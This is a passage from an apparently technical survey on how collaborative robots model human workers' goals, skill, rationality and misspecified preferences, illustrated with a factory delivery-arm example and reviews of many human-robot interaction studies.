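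*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found, in a study with 40 participants, that practice with varied, imperfect partners carries over to working with people, although scores were generally lower with people than with AI partners. The study also counted collisions per delivery, which is useful because a team can score well despite poor teamwork. In the *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) experiments, the AI could do most of the cooking alone. Each team's total stayed about the same from game to game, even as the human's and the AI's shares of it changed, whereas pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy. A delivery arm cannot assemble a cabinet alone, so a robot's success in *Overcooked* may overstate how well the same training would work on the line.

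### People as short programs

Much of what workers do is routine. A worker who always fetches two brackets and then a panel before checking the instruction sheet may not be weighing options at all. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such a person as a short computer program. In the paper's example, an observer can predict that a pedestrian at a crossing will wait for the green light without knowing where the pedestrian is going.

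The software, called ROTE, gives a language model a record of what a person has done and prompts it to write many short Python programs that would produce the same behaviour. ROTE then works out which programs are most likely using Bayes' rule, the same method used to infer goals.

Each program predicts a single action at each step. To allow for slips, the software gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. Suppose one program predicts that the worker will fetch a bracket and another predicts a panel. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each program gives its predicted action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. If the worker fetches a bracket, the odds in favour of the first program rise by a factor of 45. A noisily rational model with β = 1 would need about four steps towards the brackets to shift the odds as much. However, a single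 unusual action can rule out the right program almost as quickly.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with both older approaches. For the reasoning approach, they used AutoToM, which has a language model suggest goals and beliefs and then applies Bayes' rule to them, and for the black-box approach, they used behavioural cloning. They also asked a language model to predict the next action directly. In the first two tests, each method had to predict several moves by scripted agents or people in a simple grid world with coloured blocks. In the third, it had to predict the next action of simulated agents doing household chores. The table gives the best result for each method that used a language model, along with the accuracy of random guessing.

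| Whose actions | Random guessing | AutoToM | Language model alone | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | 17% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
| People | 17% | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Simulated household agents | 5% | 5% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behavioural cloning in all three tests. In the grid world, the cloning model had learned from 900 recordings, while ROTE worked from about 20 steps of behaviour. When the same agent was placed in a new grid world, the programs ROTE had written in the first one still predicted it better than the alternatives did. Writing the programs takes a while, but running them is fast, which would suit a robot arm that has to predict many steps ahead.

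The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning models than it seems. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly zero in every test, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. All three language models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters. A reasoning model that worked properly might have done much better.

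The tests with people also suited ROTE, because the ten participants whose moves it predicted had been told to follow particular routines, such as walking clockwise round the edge of the grid. Overall, ROTE predicted these moves about as well as a separate group of 25 people did. It did better than they did on some repetitive patterns, but much worse when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. For the household agents, forcing the programs into a strict set of states and transitions made the predictions worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that reasoning about goals and beliefs may suit such cases better.

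On the cabinet line, a short program could predict the order in which a veteran fetches parts. Unlike with a neural network, the veteran could read the program and point out mistakes. The program would be less useful if the brackets ran out, because it doesn't specify what the veteran will do when the routine becomes impossible. With a model of what the veteran is trying to build, the robot could at least identify some options.

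### Does the robot need hidden states at all?

Jung thinks robotics puts too much weight on predicting people, whichever method the designer uses. Jung grants that theory of mind has led to major advances, but expects progress in social situations to level off unless robots get a different foundation. The argument has three premises, each of which rejects a common assumption.

One premise is that social behaviour responds to the situation more than it expresses a hidden state. People say "thank you", for instance, because somebody has just done something that calls for it, not necessarily because they feel grateful. ROTE gives this some support, since short routines predicted people's moves without representing what they wanted. But when the players had goals, people predicted the moves better than ROTE did. The tomato soup is a clearer counterexample, because the situation called for onions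 as much as tomatoes, and the partner's dislike of onions explained what they did.

Jung also holds that people come to understand one another by taking part in an interaction, not by observing it from outside and drawing inferences. The best evidence for this is Fictitious Co-Play, which Jung does not discuss. It learned to work with people purely by working with many partners, and it beat an AI that had practised with a model of human behaviour. However, the black-box robot on the simulated road took part in drive after drive and learned nothing about merging, because its model gave it no reason to try, while the robot that assumed a driver with preferences had such a reason from the start.

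The remaining premise is that behaviour has no fixed meaning until somebody responds to it, so a robot should treat its own actions partly as probes. When the arm holds out a bracket, the movement becomes an offer if the worker reaches for it, or a hazard if the worker steps back, in which case the arm has to repair the situation. Researchers who infer hidden states can accept most of this. The kitchen robot that created critical decision points was also probing its partner, and it used the response to infer a recipe the partner had already chosen.

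Jung concludes that robots should learn to sustain and repair an interaction instead, partly because language models give sensible replies merely by predicting what comes next. This argument is not conclusive, because the way a system is trained does not settle whether it represents anything hidden about people. The cooking AI trained by Zhang and colleagues also learned to predict what comes next, and in doing so it came to track its partner's skill.

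### The autonomous car that both sides cite

The other piece of evidence is the autonomous car in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which Jung cites as a system that models social dynamics "rather than internal states". The car merges in front of a driver to make them slow down, or backs up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. Its designers did not program these manoeuvres as signals.

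But Swamy and colleagues based the design they call theory of mind on this same paper, taking from it the assumption that the driver can respond to the robot's future plan. Anca Dragan is an author of both papers, so the label comes partly from somebody who worked on the original car. Sadigh and colleagues do treat the two cars as one dynamical system, as Jung's description suggests, but within it they approximate the driver as an optimal planner with a reward function, which they learn by inverse reinforcement learning. The car uses this reward function, which nobody can observe directly, to predict what the driver will do. This meets the broad definition of theory of mind that Jung quotes. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the same research, also lists predictive models of human drivers among its basic components.

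A longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), is even harder to fit into Jung's scheme, because the car uses interaction to improve its inference rather than replace it. The car can inch forward at a junction to see how a human driver reacts, which is the kind of probe Jung recommends. It then uses the reaction to estimate hidden qualities such as the driver's attention and driving style, and it did this significantly better than by watching passively.

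Jung's advice is still useful for the handover, where the arm could practise with many simulated workers to learn how far to extend the bracket, when to let go and when to pull back. When choosing the part, the arm has few recordings of this worker and a short list of likely goals, and the reward model's assumptions greatly reduce the data it needs. Swamy and colleagues suggest a similar combination, using assumptions about reasoning while data is scarce and a more flexible model once there is plenty.

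The deployer should compare such designs by how much time they save and how often the worker has to stop the arm, as well as by prediction accuracy. In the driving study, the more accurate model did not always produce the better drive. The comparison also has to include occasions when the usual routine fails. For example, the arm may hold out a bracket and the worker may look up but not take it. The arm should go back to the rack if the worker wants a different part, but wait if the worker doesn't have a free hand. Good timing alone is not enough for the arm to choose correctly between these actions.

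## How detailed does the model need to be?

The arm can work out why the worker hasn't taken the bracket without modelling their mood or the angle of their elbow. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a model should be accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect the interaction's success, and can be rough about the rest. By success they mean safety, performance and the person's satisfaction.

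The feasible range of behaviour covers everything the person could do that would still get the task done. The preferred range lies inside it and covers what the person would choose to do. A robot with a poor model may push the person out of the preferred range, which makes the work slower or less pleasant. For example, an arm that offers brackets too high makes the worker stretch. If the robot pushes the person out of the feasible range as well, the task fails and somebody may get hurt. An arm that lets go before the worker can grip the bracket, for instance, will drop it.

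A detail that is essential in one task can be useless in another. Markkula and Dogar describe a study in which a person and a robot made tea together. The person had to understand quickly what the robot was reaching for, so a model of how people interpret the robot's movements helped. A model of the person's limbs would have made no difference, because people could handle their own things as they liked. But when another robot handed over dishes from a rack, the limb model was essential for a smooth handover.

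The main example is driving. If models rather than people drove all the cars around yours, you might never notice while following the car in front, as long as it kept a normal speed and braked normally. A very simple model is enough for that. If an automated car is to rely on the model, the model must also include late reactions and overly hard braking, because real drivers sometimes do both and a car that never expects them will not be defensive enough. The model only has to produce these extremes with the right probability, without explaining where the driver was looking.

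Merging is harder because the other drivers would seem strange if they changed their goals from moment to moment, never signalled, or ignored your signals. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* notes that models that only calculate each car's acceleration leave out this communication. Markkula and Dogar present their own list of what matters in merging as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

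### What the delivery arm needs to know

The deployer can test each variable in the arm's model in the same way, by asking what the arm would do differently if the variable had another value.

| Variable | What it changes | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which bin the arm goes to | One value for each bin |
| Belief about where a bin is | Whether to show a notice | Right or wrong, for parts the worker will fetch soon |
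| Skill at hanging doors | Whether to hold the door | Above or below the success rate at which holding saves time |
| Workload | Whether to ask a question now or later | Busy or free |
| Expectation of the arm | How fast to approach the bench | Likely to be alarmed or not |
| Hand position | Where and when to release a part | A few centimetres, during the handover only |

The worker's goal needs the most careful modelling, because fetching the wrong part delays the worker by 50 seconds compared with fetching the right one. But if left and right panels come from the same bin, the model doesn't have to predict which one the worker will fit first.

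The model's estimate of the worker's skill can be rough. In the earlier example, holding a door took 10 seconds and a failed attempt wasted 40, so holding saved time if the worker's success rate was below 0.75. An arm that estimates the rate at 0.8 leaves the worker alone. If the true rate is 0.7, failures waste an average of 12 seconds per door, only 2 more than holding it would have taken. If the true rate is 0.3, they waste 28 seconds, or 18 more. The model therefore needs to separate clearly weak performance from clearly strong performance, and two or three levels can do that about as well as an exact percentage.

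Knowing the operator's workload helps even less here. If interrupting a delicate step wastes 15 seconds and one question in ten would come during such a step, asking every question at once wastes 1.5 seconds per question on average. If postponing a question wastes 3 seconds, an arm that postponed only the questions that would interrupt a delicate step would reduce the average to 0.3 seconds. Perfect knowledge of workload therefore saves at most 1.2 seconds per question, and any actual estimate of workload will save less.

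Rare behaviour matters for the same reason as in car-following. A worker usually walks steadily to the rack and back, but sometimes turns round suddenly to pick up a dropped screw. The stopping-distance formula already covers this without modelling the dropped screw or the worker's attention.

### From 36 states to 36,864

A POMDP needs a separate hidden state for every combination of values its hidden variables can take. If the arm's model has four goals, three levels of skill and three levels of workload, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 hidden states. Adding whether the worker has a true or false belief about each of ten objects multiplies this by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes 36,864. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) includes two emotional variables, the worker's motivation and aggression, each rated from 0 to 2. Adding both to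 the arm's model would multiply its total by nine, to 331,776.

The planning table grows faster still. According to *How to be Helpful?* (2017), a full table of what can follow each action has this many entries:

(number of states)² × number of actions × number of observations

With ten actions and ten possible observations, 36 states need about 130,000 entries, while 36,864 states need about 136 billion.

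No planner has to fill in such a table, though. *How to be Helpful?* notes that few states are plausible at any one time, and its planner explores only those by simulating what might happen next. If only three of the ten objects have moved while the worker was away, the arm can assume the worker is right about the other seven. That leaves 36 × 8 = 288 states. The planner also plans in advance with a simplified model, then replans during the task if something rare happens. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) reduces the problem differently. Its robot estimates what a cook knows and which subtask they are on. It plans the broad stages of the job first, then the individual movements.

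Checking the model by hand has no such shortcut. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each state, asking whether the arm's planned action made sense, would need six minutes for 36 states and more than 100 hours for 36,864.

### More parameters than one person's data can settle

A detailed model also needs more data, and each worker provides only a limited amount. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics*, met this limit with a model of people solving chess puzzles beside Nao, a small humanoid robot. The model tracks beliefs (such as "the puzzle is difficult"), goals (such as quitting the session) and emotions (boredom and frustration). Each has a value from −1 to 1, which the software updates step by step:

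x_i(k + 1) = w_ii × x_i(k) + Σ w_ji × x_j(k) + new information

Here x_i(k) is the strength of mental state i at step k. The weight w_ii sets how much of that strength carries over to the next step, and each w_ji sets how strongly another state j affects state i. For example, one weight sets how much believing a puzzle is difficult adds to frustration. People differ in these weights, so the software has to learn them separately for each user.

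To check whether the data could determine a weight, the researchers fitted the model many times from different random starting values. The data determine the weight if the best fits all put it near 0.4, for example, but not if one fit gives 0.2 and an equally good one gives 0.7. In a trial with two volunteers, two sessions of 45 to 60 minutes did not provide enough data to determine all the weights, and a third session helped only slightly. The researchers then removed two beliefs, one goal and one emotion from the model.

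Ten other people took part in the main study. They did two sessions of puzzles and reported their mental states at least twice per puzzle. For each person, the researchers fitted a complete model and a reduced one, which left out the goals of getting help and changing the difficulty. They chose the version with the smaller error on data held back from the fitting and more weights that the data could determine. The right amount of detail could therefore differ between two people doing the same task.

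A good assumption can partly replace extra data. When the researchers assumed that goals and emotions change more slowly than beliefs, the share of weights they could determine from the data rose from 59% to 74%, and the error on new data fell by 11%. Fitting the model in stages then raised the share to at least 96% without making the predictions worse.

In a third session, Nao used each person's model to choose the difficulty of the next puzzle and to decide whether to reward them with a short performance, such as a dance. For half of the session, it made both choices at random. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad report that using the model increased engagement by 16%. They measured this as a fall in average self-reported boredom, from −0.14 with random choices to −0.46 with the model, which is 16% of the scale's range of −1 to 1. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.009),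 but its exact size is uncertain because only ten people took part.

People found the session less boring when Nao adapted to their reported states than when it chose puzzles at random, but this does not show that Nao needed a model of the mind to adapt. People regularly reported how bored and frustrated they were, and only the model-based controller used their answers. A rule such as "easier after frustration, harder after boredom" might have worked just as well. The other measures of engagement were less clear. Asked directly, people rated their engagement 4.7 out of 7 with the model and 4.4 without it, a difference that could be chance, though seven of the ten said they had felt more engaged with the model. A video-based measure found no significant difference, but it suited the set-up poorly because people were mostly looking at a screen. Nobody tried both the complete and the reduced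 model in the third session, so the study can't show whether the extra goals affected boredom.

Data for a model of how the worker reacts to the arm is also hard to collect. The designer can't record the reactions without knowing how the arm will behave, but the arm's behaviour depends on the model. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) avoids this problem by temporarily assuming that the person could also control the robot, and planning for both. This produces plausible human behaviour without any recordings, though real workers may not coordinate with the arm as well as the plan assumes.

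### Do better predictions lead to better robots?

All this effort would be easier to justify if a more accurate model reliably made the robot more useful. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested this with 80 people at laboratories in the United States and France. Two people at a time built towers from coloured blocks in a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove back and forth among them. The robot planned its route in the same way throughout but used five different models of people:

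- no model at all, so that it drove as if nobody were there
- people stand still
- people keep walking at their present speed and in their present direction
- a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians
- a planner which assumes that people will cooperate in avoiding collisions

Each model's error was the average distance between people's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-speed model had the smallest error at both sites, ahead of the neural network and the cooperative planner.

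When prediction errors were smaller, people were no more comfortable, and people and teams got slightly less done. This may be partly because people who walk fast are harder to predict and also finish sooner. The robot with no model reached the most destinations because it never gave way. But people felt more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the neural network, so ignoring people had a drawback that the productivity figures do not measure.

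An average error doesn't show what kind of mistake the model makes. Suppose the arm has to cross the aisle in front of the worker, and the model's prediction of the worker's position is off by one metre. If the predicted position is too far back, the arm drives out and blocks the worker. If it is too far forward, the arm waits for no reason.

The assumption that people would cooperate also failed. People did less than the robot to avoid collisions, and at the American site, where the robot was smaller, on average they did nothing to help. The cooperative planner's error was 1.51 metres at the American site, compared with 0.95 metres in France. The planner's extra structure made its predictions worse when the assumption behind it was wrong.

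The richer models were also slower. The robot updated its plan 50 times a second with the simple models, 20 times with the neural network and 8 times with the cooperative planner. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second moves about 3 centimetres between updates at the fastest rate and 20 centimetres at the slowest. The slowest rate was good enough for a robot that drove no faster than 0.3 metres per second, but a faster robot might need a simpler model. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found that driving performance depends on a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. In an earlier test with a real robot, *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) found no difference in safety or efficiency between a learned model of crowds and the constant-speed assumption.

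### Lifelike practice partners

Designers also use models of people as practice partners for robots, as in the *Overcooked* studies. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best partner is the one that behaves most like a person. They used two simulated tasks, motorway driving and taking an object from somebody's hand.

The researchers built eight models of drivers and six of people handing over an object. Some followed formulas, some were neural networks trained on recordings of people, and two of the driver models steered and accelerated at random. The researchers used several common measures to score how closely each model resembled real human behaviour. They then trained a separate robot with each model by reinforcement learning. For testing, they refitted the models to different recordings and ran every robot with every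 model of its task.

No measure of resemblance consistently identified the model that trained the best robot. One of the best known, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall spread of real and simulated behaviour. In the handover task, the model it ranked highest was the worst training partner every time, however the researchers set up the measure. The models ranked highest by another measure, density, were good partners for the handover but often poor ones for driving. The scores also depended on how the researchers summarised each movement in numbers, so two teams could rank the same models differently.

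Robots did not always do best after practising with the same kind of driver they later faced. When the other cars followed a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, the robot that had trained with that formula earned an average reward of 26.9. Five robots that had trained with other models did better. Three of these had practised with neural-network drivers, which crashed in 45% to 63% of their own simulated drives. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners taught the robots to cope with trouble. But robots that trained with the random drivers, which crashed even more often, did poorly, so the difficulty probably needs some pattern that a robot can learn.

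This supports the earlier advice to train the delivery arm with simulated workers who hesitate and make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how the arm would perform with real workers, because no people took part in the tests. The overall ranking of the robots also counted their results with the random drivers, which favours robots that can handle behaviour no real driver would show. The study concerns practice partners, so a model that the arm consults during work might still need to resemble the worker closely. The deployer can conclude that a high realism score isn't enough to decide which model to use. Markkula and Dogar make the related point that a machine-learned model can be accurate overall without anybody knowing whether it is accurate about the behaviour that matters.

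### Can anybody check what the model is doing?

When the arm acts on a detailed model, the worker and the deployer may struggle to tell why it did something. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) examined how thoroughly researchers had evaluated their systems in eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction. None of the studies had assessed fidelity, which here means that an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the robot's action. None had reported how many interactions succeeded and failed, and only two met the criterion of at least 100 participants.

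Fidelity in this sense is separate from whether the model matches the person. Suppose the arm brings a panel and its screen reads "you seemed to be heading for the panels", when the software had only followed the parts list. The worker might then deliberately walk differently, which would not change what the arm does. Bauer and colleagues used a lenient test, counting fidelity as assessed if a study had examined the model's internal reasoning at all, so the gap is probably real. If the model has one variable, a deployer can check an explanation by changing that variable and seeing whether the arm's action changes, but this takes far more trials with fifteen variables that affect one another.

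Complicated behaviour can also worry the people nearby. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares several models for a robot that does assembly work with a person. The most detailed model performed most robustly overall, but it switched between keeping out of the person's way and actively cooperating, which may have made people feel less safe. One participant said they felt less safe with it than with the two simpler versions.

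A more detailed model usually requires more sensors, such as a camera to see where the worker is looking. Each sensor can fail or need adjusting, and each collects more information about the worker, which reduces their privacy.

### When the simple model leaves out too much

Some behaviour needs a detailed model. In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce five things that drivers and pedestrians do when a pedestrian wants to cross. For instance, a driver may stop well short of the crossing to encourage the pedestrian, or speed up to discourage them. A pedestrian may slow down before crossing in front of a car that isn't giving way, even when there is time to cross.

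The researchers started with a simple model and added one psychological mechanism after another. The simple model looked only half a second ahead and reproduced two of the five behaviours. With a theory of mind about the other person's intentions, some versions could also reproduce the pedestrian's hesitation, but none reproduced the driver's stopping short or speeding up. Those two appeared when the model had both a theory of mind and considered the longer-term consequences of each action. It then stopped producing the hesitation until the researchers added noise to what the pedestrian perceives. Adding noise to the pedestrian's decisions instead did not work.

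A designer who added theory of mind to the short-sighted model and looked only at how drivers stop would have concluded that theory of mind was useless. It is therefore worth removing variables one at a time from the full model, a test called ablation that Markkula and Dogar recommend, as well as adding them one at a time to the simple one. However, these simulations measured only how well the model reproduced human behaviour, so they do not show whether an automated car would drive better with it.

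In the household simulations by Szlatincsán and colleagues, the usefulness of one kind of information also depended on having another. Letting partners in the same room share what they knew about objects shortened the tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek but hardly changed how often they succeeded. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed fewer tasks with sharing, 54.3% instead of 60.9%. When it could also see what its partner was doing, it completed 62.3%. The researchers think that without seeing its partner's actions, the model couldn't tell why objects kept turning up in new places.

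Adding even a single variable to the model can also be worthwhile. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a 2020 study of risk-taking, a robot and a person stacked cups into a tower. One version of the robot used a noisily rational model of the person, and the other also allowed for the person's attitude to risk. With the second version, people finished sooner and the robot made fewer detours to avoid them. This comparison is more informative than the one with Nao because the alternative was a reasonable simpler model rather than random choice.

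### Deciding whether to add a variable

These results suggest a procedure that a deployer can follow before adding anything to the operator model, whether the model assumes goals or is a black-box predictor:

1. Name the action that the variable would change. If the robot would act in the same way whatever its value, leave it out.
2. Calculate how much the robot would gain if it always knew the variable's true value. A real estimate can't do better than this, so if the gain is small, stop here.
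3. Look for a cheaper source of the same information, such as the task plan, the clock, a shared record or a question to the operator.
4. Check that the data from one operator can settle the new parameters, by fitting the model several times from different starting values. If the fits disagree, use fewer levels or pool data from several operators.
5. Run the robot with and without the variable, keeping everything else the same. Measure time, errors, how often the operator stops the robot and how they feel about it, and include some unusual situations. If the variable might depend on another one, test them together as well.
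6. Keep the variable only if the gain is larger than the costs in delay, sensors, checking and privacy, and repeat the test when the task or the staff change.

Suppose the company is considering a wristband that detects fatigue, so that the arm can hold glass doors for tired workers. Fatigue would change the arm's action, so it passes the first step. A fresh worker hangs 85% of the doors correctly and a tired one 60%, and workers are tired for a quarter of the doors. As before, a failure wastes 40 seconds and holding a door takes 10. Without fatigue data, the arm does best by never holding a door, and failures waste an average of 8.5 seconds per door. If the wristband always detected fatigue correctly, the arm would hold doors only for tired workers, and the average loss would be 7 seconds. The wristband can therefore save at most 1.5 seconds per door.

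The third step identifies the clock as a possible substitute for the wristband. If workers are tired for 80% of the doors in the last quarter of the shift, and for few of them earlier, the arm could simply hold every door during that last quarter. The average time lost would be 7.5 seconds per door. A perfect wristband would save only another half a second per door, or 20 seconds in a shift with 40 doors. The company should use the clock unless tired workers are also getting hurt, in which case it needs to redo the calculation using injuries instead of seconds.

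## What happens when the model is wrong, and should the robot then follow the order?

An operator model can pass every test and still be wrong about the person at the bench. A model is misspecified when its assumptions don't match the person. Suppose the worker on the cabinet line always lifts glass doors with bare hands, although protective gloves hang beside the rack. If the arm's software is built on the assumption that people mostly do what they want, it will infer that the worker dislikes gloves, and the arm will never bring them. But the worker may want the gloves and keep forgetting them.

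### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

More recordings of the worker won't settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward (what they want) combined with a planner, which turns what they want into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the actions. At least three combinations explain the bare hands equally well:

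| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses | What the arm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | Always takes the option they want | Leave the gloves |
| Gloves | Always takes the option they don't want | Bring the gloves |
| No preference | Always uses bare hands | Either |

The second row describes the forgetful worker well enough, though it looks perverse. All three rows predict that the worker will use bare hands on every future door. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof assumes the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the worker somewhere new would not help. If the designer assumes nothing about how people err, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

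The noisily rational model avoids the problem by assumption. Its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the value of each action, so a β of 1 with gloves worth −1 predicts the same behaviour as a β of −1 with gloves worth +1. Designers exclude the second version by requiring β to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but not one the software learned from the worker.

A common response is to prefer the simplest explanation, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. A colleague might say that the worker wants to be safe but forgets the gloves when in a hurry. That explanation needs a longer program, because it has to specify when and how often the worker forgets, so Occam's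 razor would count against it. This last step is partly conjecture, since nobody has proved that sensible explanations always need longer programs.

People nevertheless often agree about what somebody else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. The deployer has to give the arm some of these, such as that workers want to avoid cuts, or that they usually answer questions honestly. Even asking the worker about the gloves relies on the second assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that a method must either assume how people behave or learn it from data. Reddy and colleagues learned it from data, using tasks with known goals to find out how people misunderstood a machine's controls.

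### Does a small error stay small?

No assumption about people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong conclusion or a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this mathematically and in experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error as its divergence from the person's true behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and compared the reward the robot infers with the true one.

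In the worst case, the robot gets a person's reward badly wrong even though that person stays within a small tolerance of its model. Such a person can be constructed for any task with continuous actions, any recordings and any tolerance, however small, and the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person has a strong quirk at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose a recording shows the worker setting down a panel 41.3 centimetres from the edge of the bench. The constructed worker strongly favours that exact spot, but only if they hate clutter. The spot is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the worker's overall behaviour, yet it completely changes what the robot should infer from this recording.

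Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely. Their main result covers people whose behaviour changes smoothly with what they want, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if the worker comes to value a clear bench more and more, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

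The constant c is larger when different rewards are easier to tell apart from behaviour. If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.1 on average, so the typical error is at most about 0.32. Reducing the divergence to 0.025 halves that limit to 0.16.

The limit can be too loose to be useful on its own. Hong and colleagues show that when a person has a mistaken idea of how a machine moves, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But with five possible actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier in their formula is 1,000, so the formula allows a divergence of up to 10 for a mistake of 0.01.

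The experiments are more encouraging, since a small divergence led to a small error in the inferred reward in every case tested. In a grid world, simulated people headed for a goal past lava and a smaller reward, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. Some of them underestimated this risk, while others were short-sighted. In a version of Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

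Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled games, then gradually mixed it into the robot's model of a near-perfect player. As the share of human behaviour in the model grew, the robot's estimate of where the player wanted to land improved. However, this procedure moves the model straight towards the correct one, which a designer cannot do without already knowing the correct model. The mathematics also assumes that a correct model would identify a single reward, which sets aside the problem with the gloves. The results give a deployer good reason to refine a model that is roughly right, but no way to check whether it is.

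Misjudging the type of mistake a person makes can be especially harmful. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the person was noisily rational did far more harm than irrationality the robot knew about. One example is a person too short-sighted to notice a better reward further away. Similarly, a worker who thinks only one step ahead might take screws from a nearly empty box within reach, then have to fetch more. Software that assumes the worker planned ahead would infer a preference for nearly empty boxes.

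### When β is too high or too low

Even if the noisily rational model suits the worker, the arm may use the wrong value of β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it.

The earlier delivery example shows why. In it, the right part saves 20 seconds, the wrong one wastes 30 and a question takes 5. Suppose the worker's true β is 1, but the arm assumes 3. After one step to the right, the arm gives the bracket a probability of 0.95 and fetches it without asking. It is right only 73% of the time, so it saves 6.5 seconds on average, whereas asking would have saved 15. Now suppose the true β is 3 and the arm assumes 1. It gives the bracket a probability of 0.73 and asks, which saves 15 seconds, whereas fetching at once would have saved 17.6 on average. Overestimating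 β therefore loses 8.5 seconds per delivery, compared with 2.6 for underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version. If a person always chooses the best option, their true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. But the probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If β were 3, a worker who wants a panel would step the wrong way about once in 21 times. If β were 10, they would do so about once in 22,000 times, so an arm that assumes this value would conclude from a single wrong step that they want a bracket.

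When all goals start out equally likely, a wrong β changes how certain the arm is, but not which goal seems most likely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that the loss from a wrong rationality level grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors matter little. When the arm has other information about the goal, a wrong β can also change its best guess. In the earlier example, the plan made a bracket four times as likely as a panel, and the bracket was still the more likely goal after one step towards the panels. With β = 3 instead of 1, the bracket's probability would fall to 0.17.

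To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues asked people to pursue a goal the robot already knew and measured how reliably they did so. In simulations, the fitted value worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when people were very noisy. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted people, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

Seven people then gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting a separate β for each type of feedback improved learning from the demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for. People nearly always chose the right route, so a robot that assumes a low β for these choices may ask for poor demonstrations instead. A delivery arm should likewise have separate β values for how the worker walks, answers questions and uses the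 stop button.

Another option is to change the person's behaviour to suit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching people how a learning system interprets their preferences made their answers fit the system's assumptions better. This might work for a short questionnaire, but a worker can't be expected to walk in a way that is easy for the arm to interpret.

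### Keeping clear when predictions fail

A worker may be predictable all morning and then start walking around a coffee spill that the robot can't see. A fixed β cannot suit both situations. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses β to measure how well the model is currently working, rather than how rational the person is. After each movement, the robot updates the probabilities of about ten possible values of β. It gradually gives less weight to older movements, so its confidence can recover.

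An example with two values of β shows the effect. Suppose the arm models the worker as heading right, towards the brackets. It gives a probability of 0.9 to β = 3, which means the model works, and 0.1 to β = 0, which means it is useless. It therefore predicts a step to the right with probability 0.91. If the worker instead steps left, the probability that the model works falls to 0.46, and after a second step left it falls to 0.07. The arm now gives a step to the right a probability of only 0.53, so it has to keep clear of both sides.

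This also helps when the worker's goal is missing from the arm's list. If the worker walks past the bracket bin to get a tape measure, each step beyond the bin fits both listed goals, brackets and panels, equally badly, so with a fixed β the arm would stay confident that the worker wants a bracket. A falling β is evidence that neither goal explains the walk, so the arm can hold off fetching anything.

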